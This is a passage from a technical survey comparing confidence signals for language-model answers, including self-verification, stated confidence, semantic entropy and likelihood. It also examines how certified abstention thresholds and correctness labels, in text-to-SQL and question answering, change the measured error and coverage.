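Phalod tested self-verification on ARC-Challenge (difficult science questions) and TruthfulQA, using five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model picked the option with the highest length-averaged likelihood, then checked it. For the comparison signal, summed likelihood, the model instead picked the option with the highest sum, so the base error could differ. The table gives uncertified coverage in percent, first at 10% error and then at 20%.

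| Dataset and model | Averaged likelihood | Self-verification | Summed likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9 / 2.6 | 46.3 / 66.6 | 33.4 / 67.9 |
| ARC, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.2 / 0.7 | 9.6 / 26.2 | 9.4 / 24.1 |
| ARC, Phi-2 | 0.2 / 0.4 | 7.3 / 31.7 | 6.1 / 41.2 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.4 / 0.7 | 0.3 / 0.9 | 11.8 / 35.1 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 1.0 |
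| TruthfulQA, Phi-2 | 0.6 / 0.9 | 0.7 / 1.2 | 1.9 / 12.6 |

For Qwen 7B on ARC, self-verification raises coverage at 10% error from 0.9% to 46.3%, but the gain is mostly due to a poor baseline, averaged likelihood, which has an AUROC of only 0.555. Summed likelihood already gives 33.4% without an extra model call, so self-verification adds 13 points over it at 10% error and nothing at 20%. Certifying the 10% target would also lower the 46.3%. With 500 calibration questions, 46.3% coverage means 231 accepted answers, and the exact test at δ = 0.1 allows at most 16 errors among them, or 7%.

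Summed likelihood does well partly because it picks better answers. On ARC, Qwen 7B was right on 60.2% of questions when it chose by averaged likelihood. When it chose by summed likelihood, it was right on at least 61.2% of all questions, counting only the correct answers among the 80% it was most confident in. Phalod didn't test the obvious next step, which is to choose the answer by summed likelihood and then self-verify it.

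On TruthfulQA, summed likelihood gave more coverage for all three models in the table. For the other two models, self-checking had a lower AUROC than averaged likelihood: 0.36 versus 0.56 for TinyLlama, and 0.49 versus 0.61 for a DeepSeek reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. The DeepSeek result may not apply to reasoning models in normal use, because Phalod scored the options directly, without letting the model reason. The model got only 28% of the ARC questions right, close to guessing among four options.

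### Scoring the claims of a long answer

Goren and colleagues compared confidence signals on FactScore, a set of 183 requests for biographies, using OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b. The model's biographies averaged about 70 claims each. Instead of deleting a doubtful claim, their system replaces it with a less specific one, so "born in Warsaw, Poland" might become "born in Poland".

Coverage here is the share of information that remains. A claim's information is estimated from the number of people it fits. Wikidata, a public database, lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London, so "Born in London" scores 1 − ln(20,313) / ln(12.4 million), or 0.39. "Born in England" scores 0.28, so replacing London with England keeps about 70% of the information.

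| Signal (no certificate) | Area under risk–coverage curve × 100 (lower is better) | AUROC, original claims | AUROC, with vaguer versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 44.3 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Averaged likelihood, the best of the likelihood signals | 52.3 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Self-verification | 69.4 | 0.35 | 0.52 |

Likelihood has two disadvantages as a confidence signal for single claims. First, the model writes a biography before splitting it into claims, so the original answer gives no probability for a claim's exact wording. Goren and colleagues had to feed each claim back into the model and use the resulting probability as what they call a proxy. Second, most tokens in "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" repeat her name or complete a common phrase, so averaging over all of them dilutes the signal from "Warsaw". Using only the least likely token did worse than averaging, even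 though it should avoid this dilution, possibly because that token is often an unusual name or phrase rather than a doubtful fact.

The prompt also gave verbalized confidence an advantage, because the model saw all its claims together and wrote one to three sentences of reasoning about each before giving a number. Self-verification used only the probabilities of "True" and "False". Its AUROC of 0.35 on the original claims means it usually ranked wrong claims above correct ones. Reversing the ranking would give 0.65, but an operator would need labelled claims to know that it should be reversed.

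The comparison covers one model and one dataset and leaves out sampling signals. The grader counted a claim as wrong if it found no support for it on Wikipedia. In a separate test on ten biographies, 81% of gpt-oss-120b's claims failed this check at low reasoning effort, so no signal could have given much coverage at a strict error target.

Goren and colleagues also propose a way to choose a threshold for a target risk, and the average risk in their tests was close to the target. Their method counts a withheld claim as no error, so it doesn't certify selective risk. The proof also treats claims as exchangeable and uses a formula that assumes they are independent. Calibrating on 30% of the FactScore prompts gives about 3,800 claims from gpt-oss-120b, but they come from only 55 biographies, and a model that confuses two people will get many claims wrong at once.

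### Stated confidence and sampling at equal cost

Podolak and Verma compared stated confidence with semantic entropy, using about the same number of tokens for each. They gave DeepSeek R1-32B, an older reasoning model, 270 questions from five datasets. The model wrote ten short answers without reasoning for semantic entropy, and either answered at once or reasoned first for stated confidence.

Each cell below gives accuracy, AUROC and the highest coverage that these two figures allow at 10% error. This coverage is an upper limit, not a measured or certified value. It comes from the AUROC limit used earlier for Kotte's results, which assumes that errors become steadily more common as confidence falls.

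| Signal | All questions | Fact retrieval | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 39% / 0.56 / 6% | 51% / 0.66 / 21% | 27% / 0.59 / 6% |
| Stated confidence after reasoning | 55% / 0.72 / 31% | 53% / 0.84 / 46% | 56% / 0.73 / 33% |
| Semantic entropy, ten answers | 37% / 0.88 / 33% | 47% / 0.89 / 45% | 25% / 0.86 / 21% |

Semantic entropy ranks answers better in every column, but reasoning makes the answers more accurate. The two effects nearly cancel on fact retrieval. In mathematics, stated confidence has the higher limit because the model gets more than twice as many questions right when it reasons.

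Podolak and Verma also forced the model to keep reasoning by adding "Wait" whenever it tried to stop. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.80. Average confidence in correct answers stayed near 95%, while confidence in wrong ones fell to about 80%. On fact-retrieval questions, longer reasoning made stated confidence more informative without making the answers more accurate. Stated confidence nearly matched semantic entropy after about 200 tokens on fact retrieval and 3,500 in mathematics.

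Probes can often predict errors from the prompt alone, so the view that stated confidence only summarizes the alternatives in the reasoning seems too strong. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), internal activations explained much of the variation in stated confidence that recalibrated token probabilities missed. Reasoning may instead help the model express information it already has.

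### Newer reasoning models

In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) ran gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 17 tasks. In every run, the model reasoned and then gave an answer and a confidence percentage. With several runs, stated confidence is the average percentage among runs that gave the most common answer. The combined signal is the average of stated confidence and self-consistency. The table gives AUROC, with no certificate.

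| Signal | Runs | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Self-consistency | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Two runs with the combined signal beat eight runs with either signal alone. Needing fewer runs saves compute, since a single run could use up to 60,000 tokens. Each signal also breaks the other's ties. For example, two runs can only agree or disagree, but the percentages separate questions within each of those groups.

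Self-consistency was weaker when gpt-oss-20b reasoned at length than when it answered briefly, even with the same total number of tokens. The model may already try and reject several answers within one long chain of reasoning, so separate runs tend to give the same answer, which is sometimes wrong. Drawing ten samples may therefore be a worse choice for reasoning models than the older experiments suggest.

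### Where a threshold can fall

Models that state their confidence as a percentage reuse a few round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) tested six models on a scale from 0 to 100 and found that each used 15 to 28 different values. The three most common values made up more than 78% of each model's replies.

These values tie, as unanimous samples do. Suppose a model answers 500 calibration questions and states 95% confidence for 300 of them, 90% for 100 and less for the rest. Of the answers at 95%, 21 are wrong, and of those at 90%, 20 are wrong. At a 10% error target, the 95% group passes the exact test with δ = 0.1, but adding the 90% group raises the observed error to 10.25%, which fails. At a 5% target, even the 95% group fails. Coverage is therefore 60% at the 10% target and zero at the 5% target, and no confidence threshold gives a coverage between the two.

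Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, counted how many score levels a threshold could separate on yes-or-no tasks. Across 25 pairs of model and dataset, stated confidence gave between 1 and 13 levels. GPT-5-nano always gave practically the same value, so an operator could only accept all of its answers or none. Recalibration can't add levels, because it gives tied answers the same new value.

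Sun and colleagues asked ten sub-questions and combined the replies with a trained regression. This usually produced more than 100 confidence levels but sometimes worsened the ranking, which they measured by the area under the precision–recall curve (higher is better). The area rose from 0.80 to 0.91 for Llama 3.1 8B on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but fell from 0.98 to 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini on yes-or-no reading questions.

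An operator with access to token probabilities can average all the confidence numbers the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using the one it wrote. This needs no extra calls, and two answers that the model rated "95%" will usually get slightly different values.

Repeated confidence values also make some statistical corrections stricter than necessary. *I-CALM* corrects for testing 101 thresholds, so certifying a 10% error target requires at least 73 accepted answers with no errors. If GPT-5 mini used about 20 distinct values, most of those tests were duplicates. Correcting for ten thresholds fixed in advance would lower the minimum to 51.

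### Models trained to state their confidence

Standard reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers and doesn't penalize wrong guesses. A newer method, RLCR, also rewards accurate confidence. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains that the model writes an answer and a confidence q, and the reward combines correctness with a scoring rule for q. A common rule subtracts (q − 1)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. If the answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.27 for stating 95% and 0.21, the lowest possible, for stating 70%. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by stating the true probability that its answer is right, which is also the ideal signal for coverage.

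Training doesn't necessarily remove the ties. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that confidence written as text still clusters on a handful of values after such training. The paper's method instead reads confidence from the probabilities of two dedicated tokens and trains those probabilities directly. This method had the best accuracy and calibration among those compared on mathematics and code, and also improved selective answering.

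*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) targets coverage more directly. The rule above scores each answer separately, so it can reward changes in confidence scores that leave the ranking of answers unchanged. The new method compares answers to different questions and bases each reward on estimated abstention thresholds. This is closer to what an operator needs, but neither paper provides a certificate.

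### Telling the model the threshold

It would be simpler to state the required confidence in the prompt and leave abstention to the model. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt instructed the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below t. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, so answering had a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being correct was above t.

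The models barely responded to the threshold t. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it, although a stricter threshold should never lead to more answers. Similarly, when Goren and colleagues put thresholds of 10%, 50% and 90% into prompts for two models, the error rate didn't fall consistently as the threshold rose.

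Moon then applied the threshold outside the model, using self-verification recalibrated on labelled answers. The table gives averages over the 12 versions on 500 short factual questions. The thresholds are not certified, and the recalibration labels came from the same set of questions.

| t | "I abstain" line: coverage / error | External threshold: coverage / error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% / 18% | 46% / 29% |
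| 0.75 | 9% / 16% | 17% / 18% |
| 0.9 | 8% / 19% | 4% / 11% |

When Moon used self-verification to select the same number of answers as the models chose on their own, accuracy was only 2 to 4 points higher. That difference could be chance, so the models' own choices weren't clearly worse. The advantage of the external threshold is that an operator can adjust it.

It also needs calibration questions from the same population as the questions the system will face. When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA and applied the result to PopQA, which asks about more obscure subjects, the system answered 29% of questions at t = 0.75 and scored worse than if it had abstained on every question.

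Training may make the instruction work better. Moon fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 17% of questions at a threshold of 0.3 but 31% at the stricter 0.5. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but more than 93% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words". *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Training models by reinforcement learning to follow a stated confidence target gave fine control over the target without calibration after training, though this doesn't certify an error rate either.

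### What decides whether the report helps

The type of error seems to matter a great deal. Phalod suggests that the gap between the two datasets arises because a model can catch a slip in its reasoning more easily than a misconception it has learned, which is what TruthfulQA tests for. Phalod also notes that the datasets differ in other ways. The subject of the question matters too. In tests by Del and colleagues, stated confidence from one run had an AUROC of 0.79 on engineering questions and 0.57 on law.

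A larger model can be much better at checking itself. On ARC, self-verification's AUROC rose from 0.77 with Qwen 1.5B to 0.89 with Qwen 7B, while averaged likelihood stayed at about 0.56. The prompt can also matter. Presenting the check as an audit raised Qwen 1.5B's AUROC from 0.55 to 0.62 on TruthfulQA but made little difference on ARC. Reasoning first had a larger effect in the DeepSeek experiment.

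The choice between stated confidence and self-verification may also depend on the length of the text, but this is less clear. Stated confidence did much better on single claims from gpt-oss-120b. On Moon's short answers, self-verification had the higher AUROC for 10 of the 12 model versions, even though Moon averaged stated confidence over all possible numbers to break ties. But gpt-oss-120b is a much larger model and could reason before giving its numbers, which may explain the different results instead. When GPT-4-turbo judged other models' answers, its stated confidences were hardly better than chance.

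For a long text, an operator has to score individual claims. If a biography has 70 claims and each independently has a 98% chance of being right, the biography has only a 24% chance of containing no errors. A system that scored whole biographies would then withhold almost all of them, even if its scores were perfectly calibrated.

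## How the correctness labels change the ranking: an audit in text-to-SQL

A signal can do well in a comparison because it predicts which answers are right, or only because it predicts which answers the grading method will accept. Researchers can separate these explanations in text-to-SQL, where a model turns a question such as "How many singers are over 30?" into a query in SQL, the standard database language, and running the query gives the answer. Liu and colleagues compared six signals on this task under one certificate. They graded the answers with two automatic methods, then asked SQL experts to judge the answers from two models.

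The audit used the 508 questions of Spider-Realistic, a public benchmark, and four models trained to write SQL: Kwai-AutoSQL with 14 and 32 billion parameters, OmniSQL 32B and XiYanSQL 32B. Each model wrote 50 queries per question. The system grouped queries that returned the same result and released one from the largest group.

### Two ways to mark a query

The benchmark supplies a reference query for each question and one database for each subject area. The usual method is to run the model's query and the reference query on that database and accept the model's query if the results match. A wrong query can pass by accident: if the question asks how many singers are over 30 and every singer in the database is over 30, a query that counts all the singers gives the right number.

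Such coincidences are common. On a related benchmark, Liu and colleagues found 688 pairs of different questions whose reference queries returned identical results on the supplied database. Only three pairs still matched on a test suite, a larger set of databases with varied contents. For Spider-Realistic, the suite has 24 to 59 extra databases per subject area, and a query's results have to match those of the reference query on all of them.

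Standard labels come from the single database, and strict labels come from the suite. Every answer that passes the strict test also passes the standard one. An answer is disputed if it passes only the standard test. Disputed answers occur on 11% of questions for Kwai 32B and OmniSQL, 9% for Kwai 14B and 3% for XiYanSQL.

The same databases also determine the groups used by four of the signals: self-consistency, semantic entropy, the degree measure and the number of groups. The other two signals, the average and the highest length-averaged log-likelihood among the 50 samples, use no database. Neither is the likelihood of the released query, so the study doesn't test the version of token likelihood that needs only one run.

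### Coverage under the standard labels

The certificate limits the marginal error rate, the share of all questions answered wrongly, to 10% on average. When the groups and labels both came from the single database, coverage was between 72% and 98% for every combination of signal and model.

Even an uninformative signal would give much of that coverage. The table compares self-consistency with an uninformative signal and one that ranks perfectly. The values are approximate because they are calculated from the model accuracies and answer rates that Liu and colleagues report.

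| Model | Base error, standard labels | Coverage, uninformative signal | Coverage, self-consistency | Coverage, perfect signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwai 32B | 15% | 66% | 91% | 95% |
| Kwai 14B | 16% | 62% | At least 90% | 94% |
| OmniSQL 32B | 16% | 62% | At least 88% | 94% |
| XiYanSQL 32B | 11% | 94% | 97% | 99% |

XiYanSQL's error rate is already so close to the target that random abstention would leave 94% coverage. Certifying selective risk would be much harder. With 254 calibration questions, the marginal rule allows up to 24 wrong answers, while the exact binomial test with δ = 0.1 would allow only 16 at 91% coverage.

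Liu and colleagues say that results varied less between signals than between models. They don't list coverage by signal, but their other figures show that the signal mattered on OmniSQL, where coverage was at most 72% with average likelihood and at least 88% with self-consistency. The 72% limit follows because average likelihood released 61% of the disputed answers, and disputed answers were at least 84% as common among released answers as among all answers.

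The high coverage depends heavily on the target and the models, as a harder test shows. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* tested a model that was wrong on 55% of 800 questions. It used labels from a single database and certified selective risk. Only the loosest target, 40%, could be certified, and coverage was 16% even with all the signals combined. Agreement among samples and token likelihood had AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.68. Asking a separate language model to check the query gave 0.72 to 0.78, and combining judges from two companies gave 0.82.

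### Strict labels reveal more errors for every signal

When Liu and colleagues kept the same thresholds but switched to strict labels, the marginal error rate rose for every signal, by between 2.7 and 10.2 percentage points. For self-consistency on Kwai 32B, it rose from 9.8% to 20.0%.

Strict labels can only raise the error rate, because they only turn right answers into wrong ones. The size of the increase depends mainly on how many disputed answers a signal releases, and no signal removed most of them. With the two likelihood signals, which use no database, the error rate rose by 6.4 to 9.1 points on three of the models and by about 3 points on XiYanSQL. Changing the signal therefore doesn't solve the problem of lenient labels.

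Calibrating on strict labels brings the strict error back to about 10%, but coverage then depends on how the groups are formed. With self-consistency, coverage was 47% to 74% with groups from the single database and 74% to 92% with groups from the suite.

The difference is larger at stricter targets. In an uncertified comparison that limited strict errors to 5% of all questions, single-database groups gave no coverage for any model, while suite groups gave 56% to 63% for Kwai 32B, Kwai 14B and OmniSQL. Single-database groups fail because answering even just the questions on which all the samples agree produces too many errors. Using more databases can separate queries that agreed by accident on one, so fewer questions tie at the highest confidence.

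### Agreement signals look better under their own labels

Suite groups do well in that comparison, but the labels come from the same suite, so the shared databases might explain part of their advantage. Liu and colleagues tested this by computing each signal with both kinds of group and measuring AUROC with both kinds of label. Each cell below gives AUROC under standard labels, then under strict labels.

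| Signal | Kwai 32B, single-database groups | Kwai 32B, suite groups | XiYanSQL, single-database groups | XiYanSQL, suite groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 0.846 / 0.743 | 0.804 / 0.839 | 0.668 / 0.653 | 0.706 / 0.744 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.842 / 0.743 | 0.804 / 0.837 | 0.670 / 0.655 | 0.710 / 0.747 |
| Degree measure | 0.845 / 0.743 | 0.805 / 0.840 | 0.669 / 0.653 | 0.707 / 0.745 |
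| Number of groups | 0.815 / 0.733 | 0.777 / 0.807 | 0.672 / 0.656 | 0.711 / 0.747 |
| Average likelihood | 0.711 / 0.682 | 0.710 / 0.689 | 0.704 / 0.719 | 0.704 / 0.722 |

Switching to strict labels lowers AUROC with single-database groups and raises it with suite groups. This happened in all 16 combinations of four agreement signals and four models, and never with the likelihood signals. If strict labels were simply harder to predict, AUROC would fall with both kinds of group.

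The choice of groups also changes which signal looks best. On XiYanSQL, average likelihood beats all four agreement signals with single-database groups but loses to all four with suite groups and strict labels. The formula matters much less, because self-consistency, semantic entropy and the degree measure are within 0.005 of one another in every column.

However, a confidence signal that uses the same database as the labels doesn't always have a high AUROC. In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, agreement between query results had an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.68 for agreement between query texts, even though the labels also came from query results.

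### What the experts found

Two SQL experts judged 1,028 distinct answers from Kwai 32B and XiYanSQL, all from one of the three sampling runs. They had to run each query and did not see the signals or the automatic labels. They agreed on whether an answer was correct in 97.9% of cases. The table gives the marginal error rate at the threshold set with self-consistency, single-database groups and standard labels.

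| Labels used to measure error | XiYanSQL 32B | Kwai 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Strict | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| Experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

A certificate with a 10% target therefore allowed about twice that error rate on XiYanSQL. The strict labels weren't a safe substitute for the experts' judgments, because they gave an error rate that was too low for one model and too high for the other. The experts rejected 15% to 18% of the answers that passed the strict test and judged only 36% to 37% of the answers that failed it to be wrong.

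Many of these conflicts come from faulty reference queries in the benchmark, which adding databases can't correct. Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of the questions have a faulty reference query, based on other experts' checks of a sample. For example, one question asks for the phone number of a student named Timmothy Ward. The reference query searches for the name in lower case and finds nothing, so a model that returns the right number fails both tests.

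The expert labels give a fairer test of the two kinds of group. With these labels, suite groups raised the AUROC of self-consistency by 6.96 points on Kwai 32B (from 0.627 to 0.697), but by only 1.53 points on XiYanSQL (from 0.560 to 0.575), which could be chance. With strict labels on the same questions, the gains were 9.2 and 8.3 points. So the advantage is probably real on Kwai 32B, but most of it disappears on XiYanSQL.

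The low AUROCs affect coverage more than the difference between the groups does. The experts labeled about 20% of the answers wrong. With single-database groups, the AUROC limit used earlier for Kotte's results allows at most 41% coverage on Kwai 32B and 19% on XiYanSQL at a 10% selective-risk target. With suite groups, it allows at most 63% and 24%. The published results don't include the AUROC of likelihood under expert labels, so it is unclear whether likelihood or agreement would serve an operator better.

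### Word overlap and answer length in question answering

Question answering has the same problem in a less obvious form. Researchers often mark an answer correct if it shares enough words with a short reference. A common measure, the ROUGE-L F1 score, combines the share of the answer's words that match the reference, in order, with the share of the reference's words that the answer contains. If the reference is "Stockholm", the answer "Stockholm hosted the 1912 Summer Olympics" scores only 0.29, because it contains the whole reference but just one of its six words matches. The widely used cut-off of 0.3 would mark this correct answer wrong.

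Summed token likelihood also falls as an answer gets longer, so a long correct answer tends to get both low confidence and a "wrong" label. Likelihood then seems to have detected an error, even though the answer is correct.

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved that AUROC comparisons are biased when errors in the labels correlate with the signal. They then compared eight signals on four datasets and four models, using seven ways to mark answers. Answer length alone was competitive with real confidence signals under word-overlap and embedding-based labels, but ranked last when a language model marked the answers. The model's marks agreed better with human judgements of 450 answers.

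*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how much the AUROC of two familiar signals can change when the correctness labels change. Each cell gives AUROC with word-overlap labels, then with labels from GPT-4o-mini. The paper reports length-averaged likelihood as perplexity, which ranks answers in the reverse order.

| Model and dataset | Length-averaged likelihood | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
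| Mistral 7B, NQ-Open | 0.852 / 0.584 | 0.836 / 0.729 |
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 0.843 / 0.627 | 0.726 / 0.707 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, NQ-Open | 0.709 / 0.700 | 0.778 / 0.742 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.733 / 0.789 | 0.769 / 0.832 |

On Mistral's TriviaQA answers, likelihood leads by 0.12 with word-overlap labels and trails by 0.08 with the model judge's labels. The Llama results barely change the order. Putting example answers in the prompt generally made the two kinds of label agree more, probably because the models then gave answers in the short form that suits word overlap.

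Wrong answers sometimes really do tend to be longer. With examples in the prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the average length of Mistral's samples had a mean AUROC of 0.713, close to semantic entropy's 0.732 and well above likelihood's 0.635. This seems to conflict with Santilli and colleagues' finding that length ranked last, but the two studies used different models and prompts, and both may affect how much a model elaborates when it doesn't know the answer.

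Most signals can look good if the labels are chosen to favour them. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) looked for the labelling method that most favoured each signal. Length-averaged likelihood ranked among the top three of 14 signals in 12.5% of the question-answering comparisons when they averaged over several model judges, and in 44% when they chose the most favourable labels. For semantic entropy, the share rose from 12.5% to 33%.

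This also affects some of the certified experiments, such as Gui and colleagues' TriviaQA comparison, which used word overlap both to compare samples and to grade answers.

### Model judges are better but depend on the prompt

Model judges need checking as well. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026), a person labelled 900 answers from three small models, and seven language models judged the same answers. One prompt had instructions to reject anything the reference didn't support, and another had instructions to reject only contradictions and false details. If the reference were just "Stockholm", the answer "Stockholm, the capital of Sweden" would fail under the first prompt but should pass under the second.

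Changing the prompt had a large effect on GPT-5.4. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between 0.02 and 0.31 under the first prompt and between 0.62 and 0.78 under the second. Of the 147 answers from one model that the person had accepted, GPT-5.4 rejected 144 under the first prompt and 40 under the second. Claude Opus 4.7 was much less sensitive to the prompt, with a kappa of at least 0.69 under both.

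A judge's labels can also inflate the measured performance of signals that resemble the judge. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that error detectors based on language models looked better than they were when a language model had also supplied the test labels. Santilli and colleagues warn about using the same model as judge and signal, since its mistakes would affect both. Self-verification and stated confidence could benefit in this way if a model marked its own answers. A trained probe could also benefit by learning the biases of the judge that labelled its training data. One precaution is to use different judges for training and testing, as *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) does with a Qwen model and a Llama model. This helps only to the extent that the two judges make different mistakes.

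Using several judges also makes small differences between signals easier to interpret. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that when a single judge was used, a signal's measured performance varied with the choice of judge, with a standard deviation of up to 0.04. Using four judges roughly halved that variation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. With only one judge, a lead of 0.02 or 0.03 in AUROC is therefore weak evidence that one signal is better.

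### Random label errors are less dangerous

Labelling mistakes that are unrelated to the signals pull every AUROC towards 0.5. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, flipping 10% of the labels at random lowers an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.74 and one of 0.70 to 0.66. The better signal still has the higher AUROC, apart from sampling noise.

Random mistakes in the calibration labels usually make a certificate stricter. When Badshah and colleagues flipped labels for their judges, both coverage and the true error rate fell. In *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters claims about images, flipping 15% of the calibration labels raised abstention from 25% to 77% and lowered the true error rate from 5.4% to below 0.1%.

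Lenient labels have the opposite effect. *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026) reports that the automatic labels behind its own guarantee miss about one unsupported claim in three. If such labels mark 10% of the released claims as unsupported, and make no other mistakes, the true figure is about 15%. More calibration data with the same labels wouldn't reveal the difference.

An operator can check for this by having people judge a random sample of the released answers, without showing them the signal or the automatic labels. The sample should include answers automatically labeled correct, because the certificate doesn't count the errors among them.
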